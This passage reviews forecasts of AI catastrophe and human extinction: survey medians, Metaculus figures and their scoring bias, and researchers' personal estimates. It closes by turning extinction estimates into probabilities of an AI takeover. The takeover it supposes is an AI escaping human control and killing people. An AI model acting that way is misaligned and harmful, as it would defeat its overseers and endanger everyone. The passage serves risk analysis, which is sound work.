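The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates for a far less extreme outcome, in which AI drives an event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%.

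Superforecasters haven't always been more worried than experts. Growiec and Prettner's list of doom estimates includes an earlier figure of 0.38% from superforecasters. That is consistent with their newer figure of 70%, because the earlier question was about human extinction, while a factory accident that killed 50 people would be enough to count under the new one.

Another problem with forecasting websites is that their scoring gives users a reason to underestimate the risk of extinction. Users earn points for accurate predictions, but nobody can benefit from points after human extinction, so a user who cares only about the score should always predict survival. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a mean of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, of which AI made up about 3 percentage points. These figures may be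 too low because of the scoring.

### The warnings of September 2026

Several AI researchers gave personal estimates after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before this decade is over. His statement doesn't give a probability, since "could" might mean 1% or 50%.

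Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The summary at the top of that article gives the period as "this decade", which would leave about four years and imply a much higher risk per year.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least a 10% chance of human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss. Both spoke in interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former employees of AI companies, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník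 velkých AI laboratoří* describes. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative. Members of safety teams are overrepresented, and only 12 of the 22 interviews had been released when the article was published.

These estimates come from people who know the technology well, but they are estimates of extinction, and converting them into estimates of losing control requires further assumptions. If extinction from AI happens only after a takeover, and Greenblatt is right that a takeover leads to extinction 25% of the time, then a 10% chance of extinction requires a 40% chance of takeover. But Hubinger may not accept the 25%. If he thinks a takeover would nearly always kill everyone, his figure implies a chance of takeover only a little above 10%.
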